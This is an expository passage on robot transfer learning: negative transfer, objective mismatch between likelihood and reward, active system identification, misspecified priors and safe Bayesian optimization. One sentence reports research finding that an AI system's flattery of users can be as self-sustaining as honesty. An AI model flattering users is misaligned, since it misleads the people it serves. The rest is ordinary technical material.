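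Robots have an advantage here because the state they observe after each action serves as its label. They lack labels only for actions they haven't tried, including the dangerous ones, so label-free checks are most useful just before a robot moves.

### How often does transfer do harm?

Negative transfer means doing worse with source knowledge than without it. The natural measure is performance with the source minus performance without it, after the same amount of target data. This difference can change sign during learning, because a source may improve performance at first and reduce it later. Alam, Naghizadeh and Hoelzle (2023), in *An advantage based policy transfer algorithm for reinforcement learning*, therefore calculate a transfer measure at each evaluation during learning.

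The APT-RL algorithm is designed to prevent negative transfer by evaluating the source policy on reward. It multiplies the source's influence by exp(*A*_source − *A*_current), where each *A* estimates how good that policy's action is in the target. If the source's action is 3 units worse than the current policy's, the source has about 5% of the influence it would have if the two actions were equally good. The tests used twelve simulated walking and running tasks, including some in which the source was misleading.

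These reinforcement learning results allow a comparison with learning from scratch:

| Test | Result compared with learning from scratch |
|---|---|
| Gimelfarb and colleagues: maze with a source for every room | Better with MARS |
| Gimelfarb and colleagues: maze with one source missing | Worse with every transfer method |
| Tirinzoni and colleagues: reservoir, weighted transitions | Better |
| Tirinzoni and colleagues: reservoir, selected transitions | Better, but declining after a good start |
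| Alam and colleagues: misleading source | About the same |

Tirinzoni and colleagues call the declining result negative transfer, although it was still better than learning from scratch. If negative transfer means doing worse than learning from scratch, the clearest failure is the maze with a missing source. Another failure is the simulator that Dai and colleagues fitted to a slippery floor.

These results don't show how often negative transfer happens in general. Researchers chose the tasks to show when transfer helps or fails, and the large comparisons of transferability scores rank sources against each other rather than against using no source. A robot could therefore use a score to choose the best available source and still do worse than it would with none.

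A source that helps on average can also do harm in some places. *Transfer Risk Map* (2025) calculates a LEEP score for each pixel of a medical image, because a source may suit one part of the image and not another. Similarly, a source model could improve a robot's average performance and still be dangerous to use on stairs.

### From classifiers to robots

A robot's mistake changes its next state, unlike an image classifier's mistake, which doesn't affect the next image. A classifier that is wrong 1% of the time makes an average of one error per 100 images. If a robot's model has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first error, which takes the robot somewhere the model is always wrong, it makes an average of about 37 errors in 100 steps. This is an extreme case, since many robots recover from small errors, but it shows why a low error rate on recorded data can be misleading.

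Gimelfarb and colleagues prove a worst-case limit similar to the one for MLEMTRL. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, the predicted value of a policy can be wrong by at most 90 times the largest error in the transition probabilities. A classifier has no comparable multiplier because its errors don't build up.

The theory of multiple sources also treats the target distribution as fixed, but a robot's plan determines which states it visits. Its planner can therefore make a model's rare mistakes 20 times as common, for example by choosing to cross ice because the model wrongly predicts that the route is fast and safe. In image classification, an increase that large would take bad luck or an adversary.

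## Is the best-fitting model the right one to act on?

Choosing a robot's source model by likelihood assumes that the model with the best predictions will also lead to the best actions. This can be false even with plenty of data, because likelihood depends on every prediction error, while a decision may depend on only a few predictions. The robot's actions also determine what it observes, so it may never collect the data that would distinguish a good model from a dangerous one.

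### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Suppose a robot takes 100 steps, 99 on level floor and one at the edge of a staircase. Model A predicts each level step 0.1 nats better than model B, but it predicts the step at the edge 5 nats worse. Overall, A leads by 9.9 − 5 = 4.9 nats, or odds of about 134 to 1. But B is safer to plan with if its small errors on level floor don't change what the robot does there and A's error at the edge makes the robot fall.

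*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem. Many agents train a dynamics model by maximising its likelihood, then choose actions to maximise the reward it predicts. Training the model doesn't use the reward, so the model may be most accurate where accuracy doesn't affect the plan.

Lambert and colleagues compared likelihood and reward across 1,000 models of the pole-balancing problem and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models with higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend when the data covered the whole range of states and actions. In another test on pole balancing, further training kept improving the likelihood on held-out data after the reward had begun to fall.

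The researchers also searched for a model that predicted well but led to poor control. Starting from a pole-balancing model that achieved a reward of 176, they changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. The planned actions hardly changed except at one moment, when a small change in the model's predictions led to a very different outcome. Ordinary training would probably not produce this particular model, but the experiment shows that a model with a high likelihood can still lead to poor control.

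One remedy is to give more weight to training data near the best trajectory. Lambert and colleagues found that this improved performance when data were scarce, but reduced it when the data were too close to that trajectory, because the model then had too little training on recovering from small deviations. The remedy also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys several other families of remedies. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the mismatch is often tolerable for an agent with a single task, but becomes critical when the environment changes.

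### Tuning a simulator for the task

An engineer who cares about reward can choose the simulator's settings by reward instead of fit. *AdaptSim* (Ren, Dai and colleagues, 2023) uses a two-phase method to look for the settings that produce the best policy for the real environment, whether or not the simulated motion matches the real motion.

The first stage takes place entirely in simulation. The method picks a simulated target, trains a task policy with some initial simulator settings and runs that policy in the target. A second policy, the adaptation policy, takes the resulting trajectory as input and raises, lowers or keeps each setting. The method then retrains the task policy with the new settings, and the retrained policy's performance in the target is the reward for training the adaptation policy by reinforcement learning. After training on many simulated targets, the adaptation policy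 adjusts the settings for the real target, using a few real trials in each round.

Ren and colleagues compared AdaptSim with BayesSim, which fits the settings to the observed dynamics. One task was to swing up a double pendulum, using four simulated targets that lay outside the simulator's range of settings. In the table, a reward of 1 is the best that any settings within the range could achieve, and 0 is the reward from training on the whole range:

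| Target | Mismatch in motion: AdaptSim | Mismatch in motion: BayesSim | Reward: AdaptSim | Reward: BayesSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6 | 12.1 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 21.7 | 11.1 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 39.9 | 16.4 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 75.8 | 56.4 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Every time, BayesSim matched the motion better but earned less reward. Poor planning can't explain the lower reward, because the task used linear dynamics, for which the planner can compute the best controller exactly.

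In one experiment, a real robot arm scooped up food with a spatula. For thin slices of imitation cucumber, BayesSim correctly inferred that the pieces were cylinders, but its policy failed completely. AdaptSim incorrectly settled on ellipsoids, but its policy lifted the spatula later and succeeded 60% of the time. Each food was tested in only five trials, so the 60% is a rough figure.

Fitting the dynamics worked well when the simulator could represent the target. With such a target, BayesSim scored 0.98 and AdaptSim 0.95 on a task where the arm pushed a bottle to a chosen spot. Across the three tasks, AdaptSim did better on nine of the 12 simulated targets outside the simulator's range, BayesSim did better on two, and they tied on one.

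AdaptSim also learns from real attempts at the task, which is a drawback for a newly arrived robot. This is acceptable when failures do little harm, such as dropping a slice of cucumber. Its settings suit only the task they were tuned for. A simulator that models cucumbers as ellipsoids could lead a robot to stack them badly, and Ren and colleagues leave multiple tasks to future work.

### When likelihood does predict success

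Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020), in *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, found that likelihood can be a good guide. They trained a dynamics model on the same simulated data as a policy, then used the model's average negative log-likelihood on recorded trajectories from the target environment to predict how well the policy would transfer. Lower values predicted better transfer.

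In nine simulated targets with different physics, the relationship between the forecast and the policy's performance was almost linear. A harder test used a real robot hand that had to turn a block to one orientation after another, with forecasts based on about 500 recorded trajectories. In one training run, the forecast score (lower is better) fell from 80.7 to 61.6 and then 59.4, while the average number of successful turns rose from 1.55 to 3.35 and then 3.95. In another run, the score worsened from 59.0 to 63.0 late in training, and the average fell from 3.15 to 2.55. With only 20 attempts per policy, the decline in the second run could easily be chance, but the large early improvement in the first probably was not.

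The score was less useful for ranking good policies. Among five older policies trained with the same algorithm, it correctly identified the two that managed fewer than five turns. Two others had almost identical scores, 59.4 and 59.5, but averaged 30.7 and 16.5 turns respectively. The policy with the best score, 55.4, averaged 17.3 turns.

These results are compatible with objective mismatch. Zhang and colleagues used their dynamics model's likelihood to measure how unfamiliar the target would be to a policy trained on the same data, and never used the model to choose actions. In the experiments by Lambert and colleagues, the planner used the model to search for promising actions, so it could exploit the model's errors. This happened with the two-legged robot whose learned model wrongly predicted steady walking.

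The choice of data also helps to reconcile the results, since the recordings came from robot hands doing the task, and Lambert and colleagues likewise found the clearest relationship on trajectories from successful runs. Likelihood on relevant data is therefore a reasonable way to reject a bad source model. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between two models that both fit fairly well, especially if a planner will then use the chosen model to search for actions. A robot that has just entered a new environment also has far fewer than 500 trajectories.

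Even relevant data can favour an unhelpful model if they contain only failures. For example, a pessimistic prior can correctly predict a robot's failed gaits without identifying a better one to try.

### A measure of similarity from control theory

Control engineers have another way to compare systems, which gives more weight to differences that affect feedback control. Sorocky, Zhou and Schoellig (2020), in *Experience Selection Using Dynamics Similarity for Efficient Multi-Source Transfer Learning Between Robots*, adapted it to choose among source robots. They have each robot follow a target that moves back and forth at a steady frequency. The robot's response has a gain, which is the size of its motion relative to the target's, and a delay. A complex number *z* records both, with the gain as its length and the delay as its angle. The distance between two robots at that frequency is

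*ψ* = |*z*₁ − *z*₂| / (√(1 + |*z*₁|²) √(1 + |*z*₂|²)),

and the overall distance is the largest value of *ψ* over the frequencies of interest. It lies between 0 and 1. The formula comes from the *ν*-gap, a measure in robust control theory, which studies controllers that work despite errors in the model. A controller designed for one linear system will also stabilise another that is close enough by this measure.

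The formula treats prediction errors differently from likelihood. For systems with no delay, the distance between gains of 10 and 20 is only 0.05, while the distance between gains of 0.5 and 1 is 0.32. Squared prediction error would rank the first pair as much further apart. A simple feedback loop turns a gain of *g* into *g*/(1 + *g*), which gives 0.91 and 0.95 for the first pair and 0.33 and 0.50 for the second, so it almost removes the first difference but leaves much of the second.

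Sorocky and colleagues tested the measure on a small quadrotor, a Crazyflie weighing 36 g. Five source quadrotors, two of them simulated, each supplied a model of which commands produce a desired motion. The target quadrotor used one of these models as a starting point and corrected it from its latest 50 measurements as it flew 15 hand-drawn paths:

| Source | Distance from target | Reduction in tracking error |
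|---|---|---|
| Crazyflie, 31 g | 0.07 | 67.2% |
| Crazyflie simulator | 0.19 | 66.2% |
| Parrot ARDrone 2.0 | 0.44 | 57.9% |
| ARDrone simulator | 0.48 | 52.1% |
| Parrot Bebop 2 | 0.52 | 12.3% |

The distances ranked the five sources correctly before any transfer. On some paths, the Bebop's model made the target fly worse than it did with its original controller alone, so the measure gave advance warning of negative transfer.

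The distances did not predict how much worse a source would be. The last two sources are almost the same distance from the target, yet one halved the error and the other hardly helped. Sorocky and colleagues say that a threshold guaranteeing a benefit would be useful, but they don't have one, and the underlying theory covers linear systems. An engineer might also have guessed that another Crazyflie would be the best source. The experiment did not include selection by likelihood, so it doesn't show whether the control measure would choose better sources than likelihood would.

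### A car that only brakes gently

All these methods need data that show the relevant difference between the models. Suppose a car in a new place has two source models of the road. One has a friction coefficient of 0.7, roughly that of dry asphalt, and the other has 0.3, roughly that of packed snow. The car's maximum braking deceleration is the friction coefficient times 9.81 m/s², which gives 6.9 m/s² under the first model and 2.9 m/s² under the second.

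If the car brakes gently at 2 m/s², both models predict that it will decelerate at exactly 2 m/s², so their likelihoods are equal and the log odds don't change. If the probability of good grip starts at 95%, it is still 95% after a thousand gentle stops. Tempering and resampling can't help, because these stops contain no evidence about which model is right.

The models disagree once the car brakes harder. The table assumes that the car measures its deceleration with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s²:

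| Braking requested | Predicted with friction 0.7 | Predicted with friction 0.3 | Average evidence per measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 0 nats |
| 3.5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 1.7 nats |
| As hard as possible | 6.9 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 86 nats |

A car's stopping distance is speed²/(2 × deceleration). From 10 m/s, this is 7.3 m with a friction coefficient of 0.7 and 17.0 m with a coefficient of 0.3. If an obstacle appears 10 m ahead, the high-friction model predicts that the car will stop with 2.7 m to spare. On a slippery road with a coefficient of 0.3, the car would hit the obstacle at 6.4 m/s. A single measurement during the emergency stop would correct the car's friction estimate, but too late to avoid the collision.

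### How a wrong model stays in favour

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe the general case. An agent's behaviour and beliefs are in a Berk–Nash equilibrium if they meet two conditions:

- The behaviour is optimal according to the beliefs.
- The beliefs give weight only to the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over the situations that this behaviour produces.

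They prove that if a Bayesian agent's behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. The proof covers agents that maximise their immediate payoff and don't act in order to learn. Actions the agent never takes have no weight in the average, so its beliefs about them can stay wrong indefinitely. The gently braking car meets both conditions as long as its route never requires a hard stop. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, because everything the agent observes agrees with its beliefs.

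A wrong belief can also survive when the agent tries every action regularly. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor praises good performances and criticises poor ones. The student's performances are independent, so feedback has no effect, and an unusually poor performance is normally followed by a better one. The instructor doesn't know about this regression to the mean. If she criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, performance improves by an average of 0.8 standard deviations after criticism and falls by the same amount after praise. She concludes that criticism improves performance and praise worsens it.

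This belief leads her to criticise some above-average performances too, which strengthens the belief. If she criticises everything up to one standard deviation above average, the apparent advantage of criticism over praise grows from 1.6 to 1.8 standard deviations. Collecting more data of this kind never corrects the belief, because none of her models allows for regression to the mean. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out that agents in this theory never consider that all their models might be wrong, and only an outside analyst does. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems and finds that flattering users and being honest with them can both be self-sustaining.

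Random exploration doesn't always solve the problem. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studied Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a model at random according to its posterior weights and acts as if that model were true. With two models that recommend different actions, the long-run result depends on which model each action's data favour:

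| What the data favour | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| The model that recommended the action | The agent settles on one model, and early chance affects which |
| The same model, whichever action the agent takes | The agent settles on that model |
| The model that did not recommend the action | The agent keeps switching |

The last row describes the robot that alternates between long and short strides on a dusty floor. The first row is more dangerous, because the agent can become certain of a model that leads it to choose the worse action. Suppose each action adds an average of 2 nats to the log odds in favour of the model used to choose it. An agent with 99% of its weight on the wrong model uses the right one about once in 100 steps. That step adds 2 nats for the right model, while the other 99 add 198 nats for the wrong one, so the agent becomes more confident in the wrong model and explores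 even less.

Dai, Chen and Qian's summary lists no long-run loss when one model fits better under both actions. This is true only if that model also recommends the better action. Suppose two actions earn 0 and 1 on average. A model that predicts 2 and 1.5 is closer to the truth about both actions than one that predicts −3 and 5, but it recommends the wrong action. Objective mismatch can therefore remain even after the agent has tried every action.

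*A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* (Zhu and Han, 2026) proposes a method that deliberately explores among models in Markov decision processes. In numerical tests, the method converged to the model with the smallest KL divergence. This exploration keeps a learner from getting stuck on a worse-fitting model through bad luck, but acting on the best-fitting model can still lead to bad decisions.

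### Tests that tell the models apart

The robot could test its models on purpose. For example, the car could brake at 3.5 m/s² on an empty, straight road. Three independent measurements would give about 5 nats of evidence on average, or odds of about 175 to 1. But the test distinguishes the models because one of them predicts that the tyres will reach their limit. If that model is right, the car will slide briefly, so the test is safe only where there is room to slide.

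Roboticists call this active identification. For a simulator with adjustable settings, they usually measure how informative a motion is by its Fisher information,

**F** = (1/*σ*²) Σ **J**ᵀ**J**,

where **J** contains the rates at which the predicted next state changes with each setting, and *σ* is the size of the noise. The inverse of **F** gives a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate of the settings. A common method chooses the motion that minimises the sum of these limits.

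Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, used this method on a real four-legged robot carrying a 4.7 kg load. They first fitted a simulator to data from hand-designed motions. They then searched for more informative commands, ran them on the robot and fitted the simulator again. The table shows the errors of policies trained in each simulator, relative to an error of 1 for the original simulator:

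| Task on the real robot | After hand-designed motions | After informative motions |
|---|---|---|
| Jump forwards | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Jump and turn | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Follow speed commands | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Follow tilt commands | 0.96 | 0.73 |

Part of the improvement could come from having more data. But for the forward jump, a second round of data from random commands helped less than data from the informative commands, so the choice of motion mattered too.

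More vigorous motion is not always more informative. Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, give the example of a sliding mass whose position changes at each step by

*θ* × force − *φ* × velocity + noise,

where *θ* is its response to force and *φ* is its damping. The information about *θ* that remains when *φ* is also unknown is

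Σ force² − (Σ force × velocity)² / Σ velocity²,

divided by the noise variance. If force and velocity both equal 1 for ten steps, the result is 10 − 100/10 = 0. Doubling both gives 40 − 1,600/40, which is still 0, because a stronger response with more damping would produce the same motion. If the robot instead pushes for five steps while the mass is nearly still and lets it coast for five, the result is about 5.

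The usual method penalises this kind of overlap, but larger motions also improve its score, so it may favour violent movements over ones that separate the settings. Shin and colleagues therefore give less weight to the size of a motion and score each setting on the part of the motion that isolates it best. Across several simulated systems, including a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a quadrotor, this reduced the error in the estimated settings by an average of 39.6% compared with the best earlier active method. In a test on a real humanoid, the estimated settings captured the robot's motion accurately.

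Informative motions can strain a robot. In Sobanbabu and colleagues' experiments, the informative commands made the robot move faster and use more high-torque gaits, such as pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together. They warn that training a policy directly to seek information can produce erratic behaviour, so they change only the commands sent to an existing walking policy. Shin and colleagues also keep the policy fixed for safety. This reduces the risk, but both groups choose the commands in a simulator whose settings they don't yet trust. Sobanbabu and colleagues did not extend the active stage to their humanoid, partly because its dynamics are safety-critical.

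Choosing a test by Fisher information can even lead to harder braking than necessary, because Fisher information measures only the effect of small changes around a best guess. If the best guess for friction is 0.7, a slightly different value makes no difference to any stop below about 6.9 m/s², so only near-maximum braking appears informative. Comparing the two source models directly shows that braking at 3.5 m/s² is enough to tell them apart. A short list of source models therefore helps in designing gentle tests, provided one of them is close to the truth.

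If every model is wrong, a test may select a model that predicts the test well but not the task. For example, braking hard in a straight line could select a model that poorly predicts how the car corners. Ren and colleagues prefer to learn from attempts at the task itself for a similar reason: you can't learn from pushing food around a table how it behaves when a spatula hits it quickly. For a car on an icy bend, though, attempting the task is also the most dangerous test.

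## How does a confident wrong choice cause harm early in deployment?

A robot that is unsure which model to trust can move slowly, keep its distance and test the ground. As one model gains weight, the expected benefit of these precautions falls, and a robot that minimises its expected loss eventually drops them. If the favoured model is wrong, the robot then acts boldly where that is dangerous, and may cause harm before it has enough data to correct the mistake. The car that has only braked gently faces this risk when an obstacle appears.

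### When does confidence end caution?

Suppose the walking robot can safely walk fast on hard floor, but on carpet one fast step in ten ends in a fall, with a loss of 10,000. A fast step on carpet then has an average loss of 1,000. A slow step has a loss of 1 on either floor because it takes longer. If *p* is the weight on carpet, a fast step has an expected loss of 1,000*p*, so the robot should walk slowly until *p* falls below 1 in 1,000. At that threshold, the log odds for hard floor are ln 999, or 6.9 nats. Each step on hard floor adds 2 nats on average, so a robot that starts with equal weights starts walking fast after about four steps.

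More generally, caution pays until the log odds in favour of the leading model exceed

ln(*C*/*c* − 1),

where *C* is the cost of acting boldly if the other model is true and *c* is the cost of caution. Because of the logarithm, much higher stakes buy only a little more caution. If a fast step on carpet cost 1,000,000 on average, the threshold would be 13.8 nats, which the robot would reach after seven steps.

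This is reasonable if one of the models is exactly right. When the carpet model is true and the weights start equal, the chance that the odds against it ever reach *K* to 1 is at most 1/*K*. A robot on carpet therefore has at most a 1 in 999 chance of ever walking fast. The guarantee fails when the models are wrong:

| Real floor | Chance that the robot starts to walk fast |
|---|---|
| Carpet, exactly as modelled | At most 0.1%, however long it walks |
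| Carpet, but steps vary by 0.4 m instead of 0.2 m | About 10% |
| Steps average 0.8 m | About 40% within 25 steps, and certain eventually |
| Polished floor, steps average 1.2 m | Nearly certain, usually after about two steps |

Neither model describes the polished floor, and a robot that walks fast there may well slip. Yet the robot stops being cautious in half the time it would take on an ordinary hard floor.

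A strong prior can remove the cautious period. A robot that starts with a 99.95% probability of hard floor has log odds of 7.6 nats, which is already past the threshold, so it walks fast on its first step, before it has observed anything in the target environment.

### How long does the mistake last?

If the wrong model leads by *L* nats and each new observation favours the right one by *D* nats, the odds return to even after about *L*/*D* observations. Ten average steps on hard floor give a robot's hard-floor model a lead of 20 nats, or odds of 485 million to 1, which are more extreme than any prior odds an engineer would choose. If the robot then walks through a doorway onto carpet, the evidence from the hard floor counts against the right model, and at 2 nats per step the robot needs ten steps to undo it.

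The robot slows down once the hard-floor model's lead falls below 6.9 nats, before the odds are even. From a lead of 20 nats, this takes seven steps on carpet. If each fast step has a 10% chance of causing a fall, the robot has a 52% chance of falling before it slows down. A longer record on hard floor lengthens the delay. After 1,000 steps there, the lead is 2,000 nats, and the robot would take 997 fast steps on carpet before slowing down.

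One remedy is to score the models only on recent observations. With a window of the last five steps, the average log odds after *k* steps on carpet are 10 − 4*k*. They fall to 6 after one step, which is enough to make the robot slow down, and after three steps the carpet model scores higher.

The threshold also makes the robot needlessly cautious at times. On hard floor, a five-step window gives an average lead of 10 nats with a standard deviation of 4.5, so the lead is below the threshold about a quarter of the time. A ten-step window reduces this to 2%, but the robot then needs four steps on carpet before it slows down.

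### What does a wrong prior cost?

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, proved a general limit on the damage. Their agent chooses repeatedly among actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. It uses Thompson sampling, acting on one randomly drawn environment at a time. Compared with the same agent using the correct prior, it loses at most

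2*H*²*εB*

in total reward. *H* is the number of steps, and *B* is the largest possible difference between two actions' average rewards. The distance *ε* between the priors is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event.

In the proof, the wrong posterior is never more than 2*ε* from the correct one, averaged over the possible histories. The chance that the wrong prior changes the agent's choice is therefore at most 2*ε* at each step, and at most 2*εH* over the whole task. Once a choice has changed, the agent can lose up to *B* on each of the *H* steps.

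The square of *H* is unavoidable in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors for which the loss is close to *H*²*ε*/2 when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there are many more actions than steps. The limit also grows if the agent draws several environments at each step and follows the most optimistic one.

Simchowitz and colleagues conclude that performance degrades gracefully, which is true when errors are small and stakes are modest. If the priors differ by 0.01 and the task lasts ten steps, the agent loses at most 2*B* out of a possible 10*B*. But if *B* is 1,000, as it roughly is for the robot that may fall, a loss of 2*B* is 200 per step, while the robot loses only 1 by taking a slow step.

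The limit soon becomes useless when the prior is badly wrong. Suppose hard floor and carpet are equally common, but the robot starts out 95% sure it is on hard floor. The priors differ by 0.45, and from the second step onwards the limit exceeds the largest possible loss.

The limit also averages over all the environments the agent might meet. If 1% of sites have a kind of floor that the robot's prior leaves out, *ε* may be only 0.01, but a robot at one of those sites faces the full harm.

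The proof also doesn't cover a robot with a sharp threshold for caution, because it requires that a small change in the weights cause only a small change in the action probabilities. Weights of 0.0009 and 0.0011 on carpet are nearly the same, but the robot walks fast with the first and slowly with the second.

In a very long task, a Bayesian agent can usually recover from a wrong choice if its prior gives the true environment any weight. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that eventual recovery helps little in a short task. Their example is a news website that has only a few chances to recommend an article before a new visitor leaves.

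### The first few examples can make predictions worse

An agent's first observations can make its predictions worse. Suppose the robot gives its two floor models equal weight on a rug where steps average 0.75 m. Its average prediction is 0.8 m, an error of 5 cm. The carpet model is closer to the true average than the other model, so its weight rises as the robot walks, and the prediction moves towards 0.6 m, where the error is three times as large, at 15 cm.

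*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) describes the same effect in language models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Lin and Lee call it early ascent because the error rises before it falls. In their theory, the model learns groups of similar tasks during training. The examples in the prompt change the weights on these groups, which can retrieve a familiar task, and gradually change the task at the centre of each group, which lets the model learn a new one. With few examples, retrieval usually has the larger effect.

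The theory treats a task as a linear function with coefficients **w** and inputs centred on **μ**. The most misleading group is the one that minimises

‖**μ***ₘ* − **μ**\*‖²/(2*σₓ*²) + [((**w***ₘ* − **w**\*)ᵀ**μ**\*)² + *dτ*²‖**w***ₘ* − **w**\*‖²]/(2*σ*ᵧ²).

Stars mark the actual task, and *m* marks the centre of a group. *σₓ*² and *σ*ᵧ² are the model's assumed noise variances for inputs and answers, *τ*² is the actual variance of the inputs, and *d* is their number of dimensions. The first part is small if the group's inputs resemble those in the prompt, and the second is small if its function fits the answers. A group can therefore receive the weight because its inputs resemble the prompt's, even if its function is wrong. The group that receives the weight resembles the nearest model in Berk's theorem.

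Lin and Lee prove that early ascent occurs under two conditions:

- The error with no examples is smaller than the error from relying entirely on the most misleading group's function.
- The tasks within each group are sufficiently alike, which makes the model slow to learn a new one.

In one of their calculations, the misleading group dominated up to 32 examples, and the error fell only after that. The robot on the rug meets the first condition, but its error would never fall, because its two floor models are fixed.

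Real language models provide suggestive evidence. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 scored 76.2% on a test of predicting missing words with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Earlier researchers attributed the dip with one example to the prompt's distracting format. Lin and Lee offer another explanation, that the model retrieved the wrong task. In an informal test, they gave GPT-3.5 an English question about the colour of apples with its Korean translation, followed by an English question about bananas. The model should have translated the second question but instead answered it in Korean.

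A test of GPT-4 shows the retrieval more directly. The examples in the prompt followed a modified rule for addition. GPT-4 gave the ordinary sum 25% of the time with no examples and 66% of the time with two. With two examples, it followed the modified rule only 4% of the time, but with eight it did so 76% of the time. The first examples pushed it towards the wrong rule, although its error on the modified rule never rose, because it was already 100% with no examples.

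Lin and Lee acknowledge that real training tasks are more complex than linear functions, and their theory assumes noise-free answers. All three language models are several generations old, so the results don't show how often current models make this mistake.

### When a "safe" method has the wrong prior

None of the robot studies described so far traces a physical accident to a wrong choice among source models. The nearest case is the Minitaur, whose motors exceeded their current limits when it relied on an inaccurate simulator. An investigator who wanted to blame an accident on the wrong choice would need a record of each model's weight before the accident and of what the robot would have done using the other models. Researchers have instead counted violations of safety rules in simulation.

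Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, studied SafeOpt, a method for tuning settings, such as those of a robot's controller, without trying a dangerous one. A setting is safe if its performance is above a fixed threshold. SafeOpt starts from a setting that is known to be safe and fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. It then assumes that the true performance lies within

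*μ*(*x*) ± *βσ*(*x*),

where *μ* is the predicted performance, *σ* is the uncertainty and *β* sets the width of the range. It tries a new setting only if the lower end of the range at a nearby safe setting, minus the largest drop possible over the distance between them, is still above the threshold.

SafeOpt's guarantee requires a value of *β* that depends on an upper limit on the unknown function's norm, a measure of how large and irregular the function is. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive this limit from realistic prior knowledge. In practice, users have simply set *β* to 2, 3 or 4.

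The researchers tested the consequences on 100 artificial functions, each with a norm of 10, and ran each method 10,000 times on each function:

| Method | Runs with a violation | On the worst function | Runs that never got started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, *β* = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.5% |
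| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.9% |

An average failure rate can greatly understate the risk to a robot, which faces one particular new environment. A method that fails in 4% of runs on average could fail in 29% if that environment resembles the function on which the method failed most often. An overly cautious prior avoided violations, but it often prevented the optimiser from exploring at all.

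In another test, the Gaussian process assumed that performance varied over distances four times as long as the true ones. The paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs, but in 943 of 10,000 runs, or 9.43%, on the worst function. The overall rate can't be higher than the rate on the worst function, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Fiedler and colleagues' remedy, LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It allows a new setting only if

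measured performance − *E* − *L* × distance ≥ threshold,

where *E* is the largest possible measurement error and *L* is the steepest possible slope of the function. Suppose the threshold is 0, a setting scores 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 and the slope is at most 2. Every setting within a distance of 0.2 is then safe. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, so a bad prior can waste trials but can't cause a violation.

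This guarantee depends on both limits being correct. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated the slope limit from the true function and added 10%, which an engineer with an unfamiliar robot couldn't do. SafeOpt used slope limits calculated in the same way, so the comparison is fair, but LoSBO's zero violations are partly due to having an accurate slope limit. An engineer may still find it easier to judge how quickly performance can change than to guess a norm.

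### An accurate prior that led to more accidents

In *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) counted how often a simulated agent entered unsafe squares while learning to cross a narrow bridge. Each move went in the intended direction 96% of the time and otherwise slipped in a random one. The agent didn't know these probabilities. Its prior worked like imagined earlier tries of each action in each square, and the agent added its real observations to them.

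It then estimated the risk of entering an unsafe square within two steps and rejected actions above a fixed risk limit. If no action met the limit, it took the one that seemed least risky. The table converts the average results of ten agents to rates per 100 episodes, when the agent could choose among five actions:

| Prior probability that a move goes as intended | Risk limit | Unsafe entries | Successful crossings |
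|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (5 imagined tries) | 1% | 27.9 | 33.7 |
| 20% | 33% | 10.8 | 80.9 |
| 75% (16 imagined tries) | 1% | 0.1 | 76.9 |
| 75% | 33% | 6.4 | 84.9 |
| 96% (100 imagined tries) | 1% | 2.9 | 81.5 |
| 96% | 0.33% | 0.2 | 84.3 |
| No safety method | None | 66.0 | 27.6 |

With a risk limit of 1%, the agent with the accurate prior entered unsafe squares nearly 30 times as often as the one with the vaguer prior. Mitta and colleagues explain that the accurate prior gave a 1% chance of slipping sideways into an unsafe square, so the agent was willing to walk right beside one. The vaguer prior gave a 6.25% chance, and that agent kept one square further away. The agent with the accurate prior estimated the risk correctly but took it many times. With a stricter limit, it was nearly as safe as the other agent and crossed more often.

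The vaguer prior lost its advantage when the agent could also move diagonally. With a limit of 1%, both agents entered unsafe squares in about 3% of episodes, and the one with the vaguer prior hardly ever reached the goal.

The agent with no prior knowledge did badly under the strict limit for a different reason. Near danger, it rated every action as too risky, so it picked one at random. If that action seemed harmless, the agent kept repeating it. In one square, it mostly stood still until it slipped.

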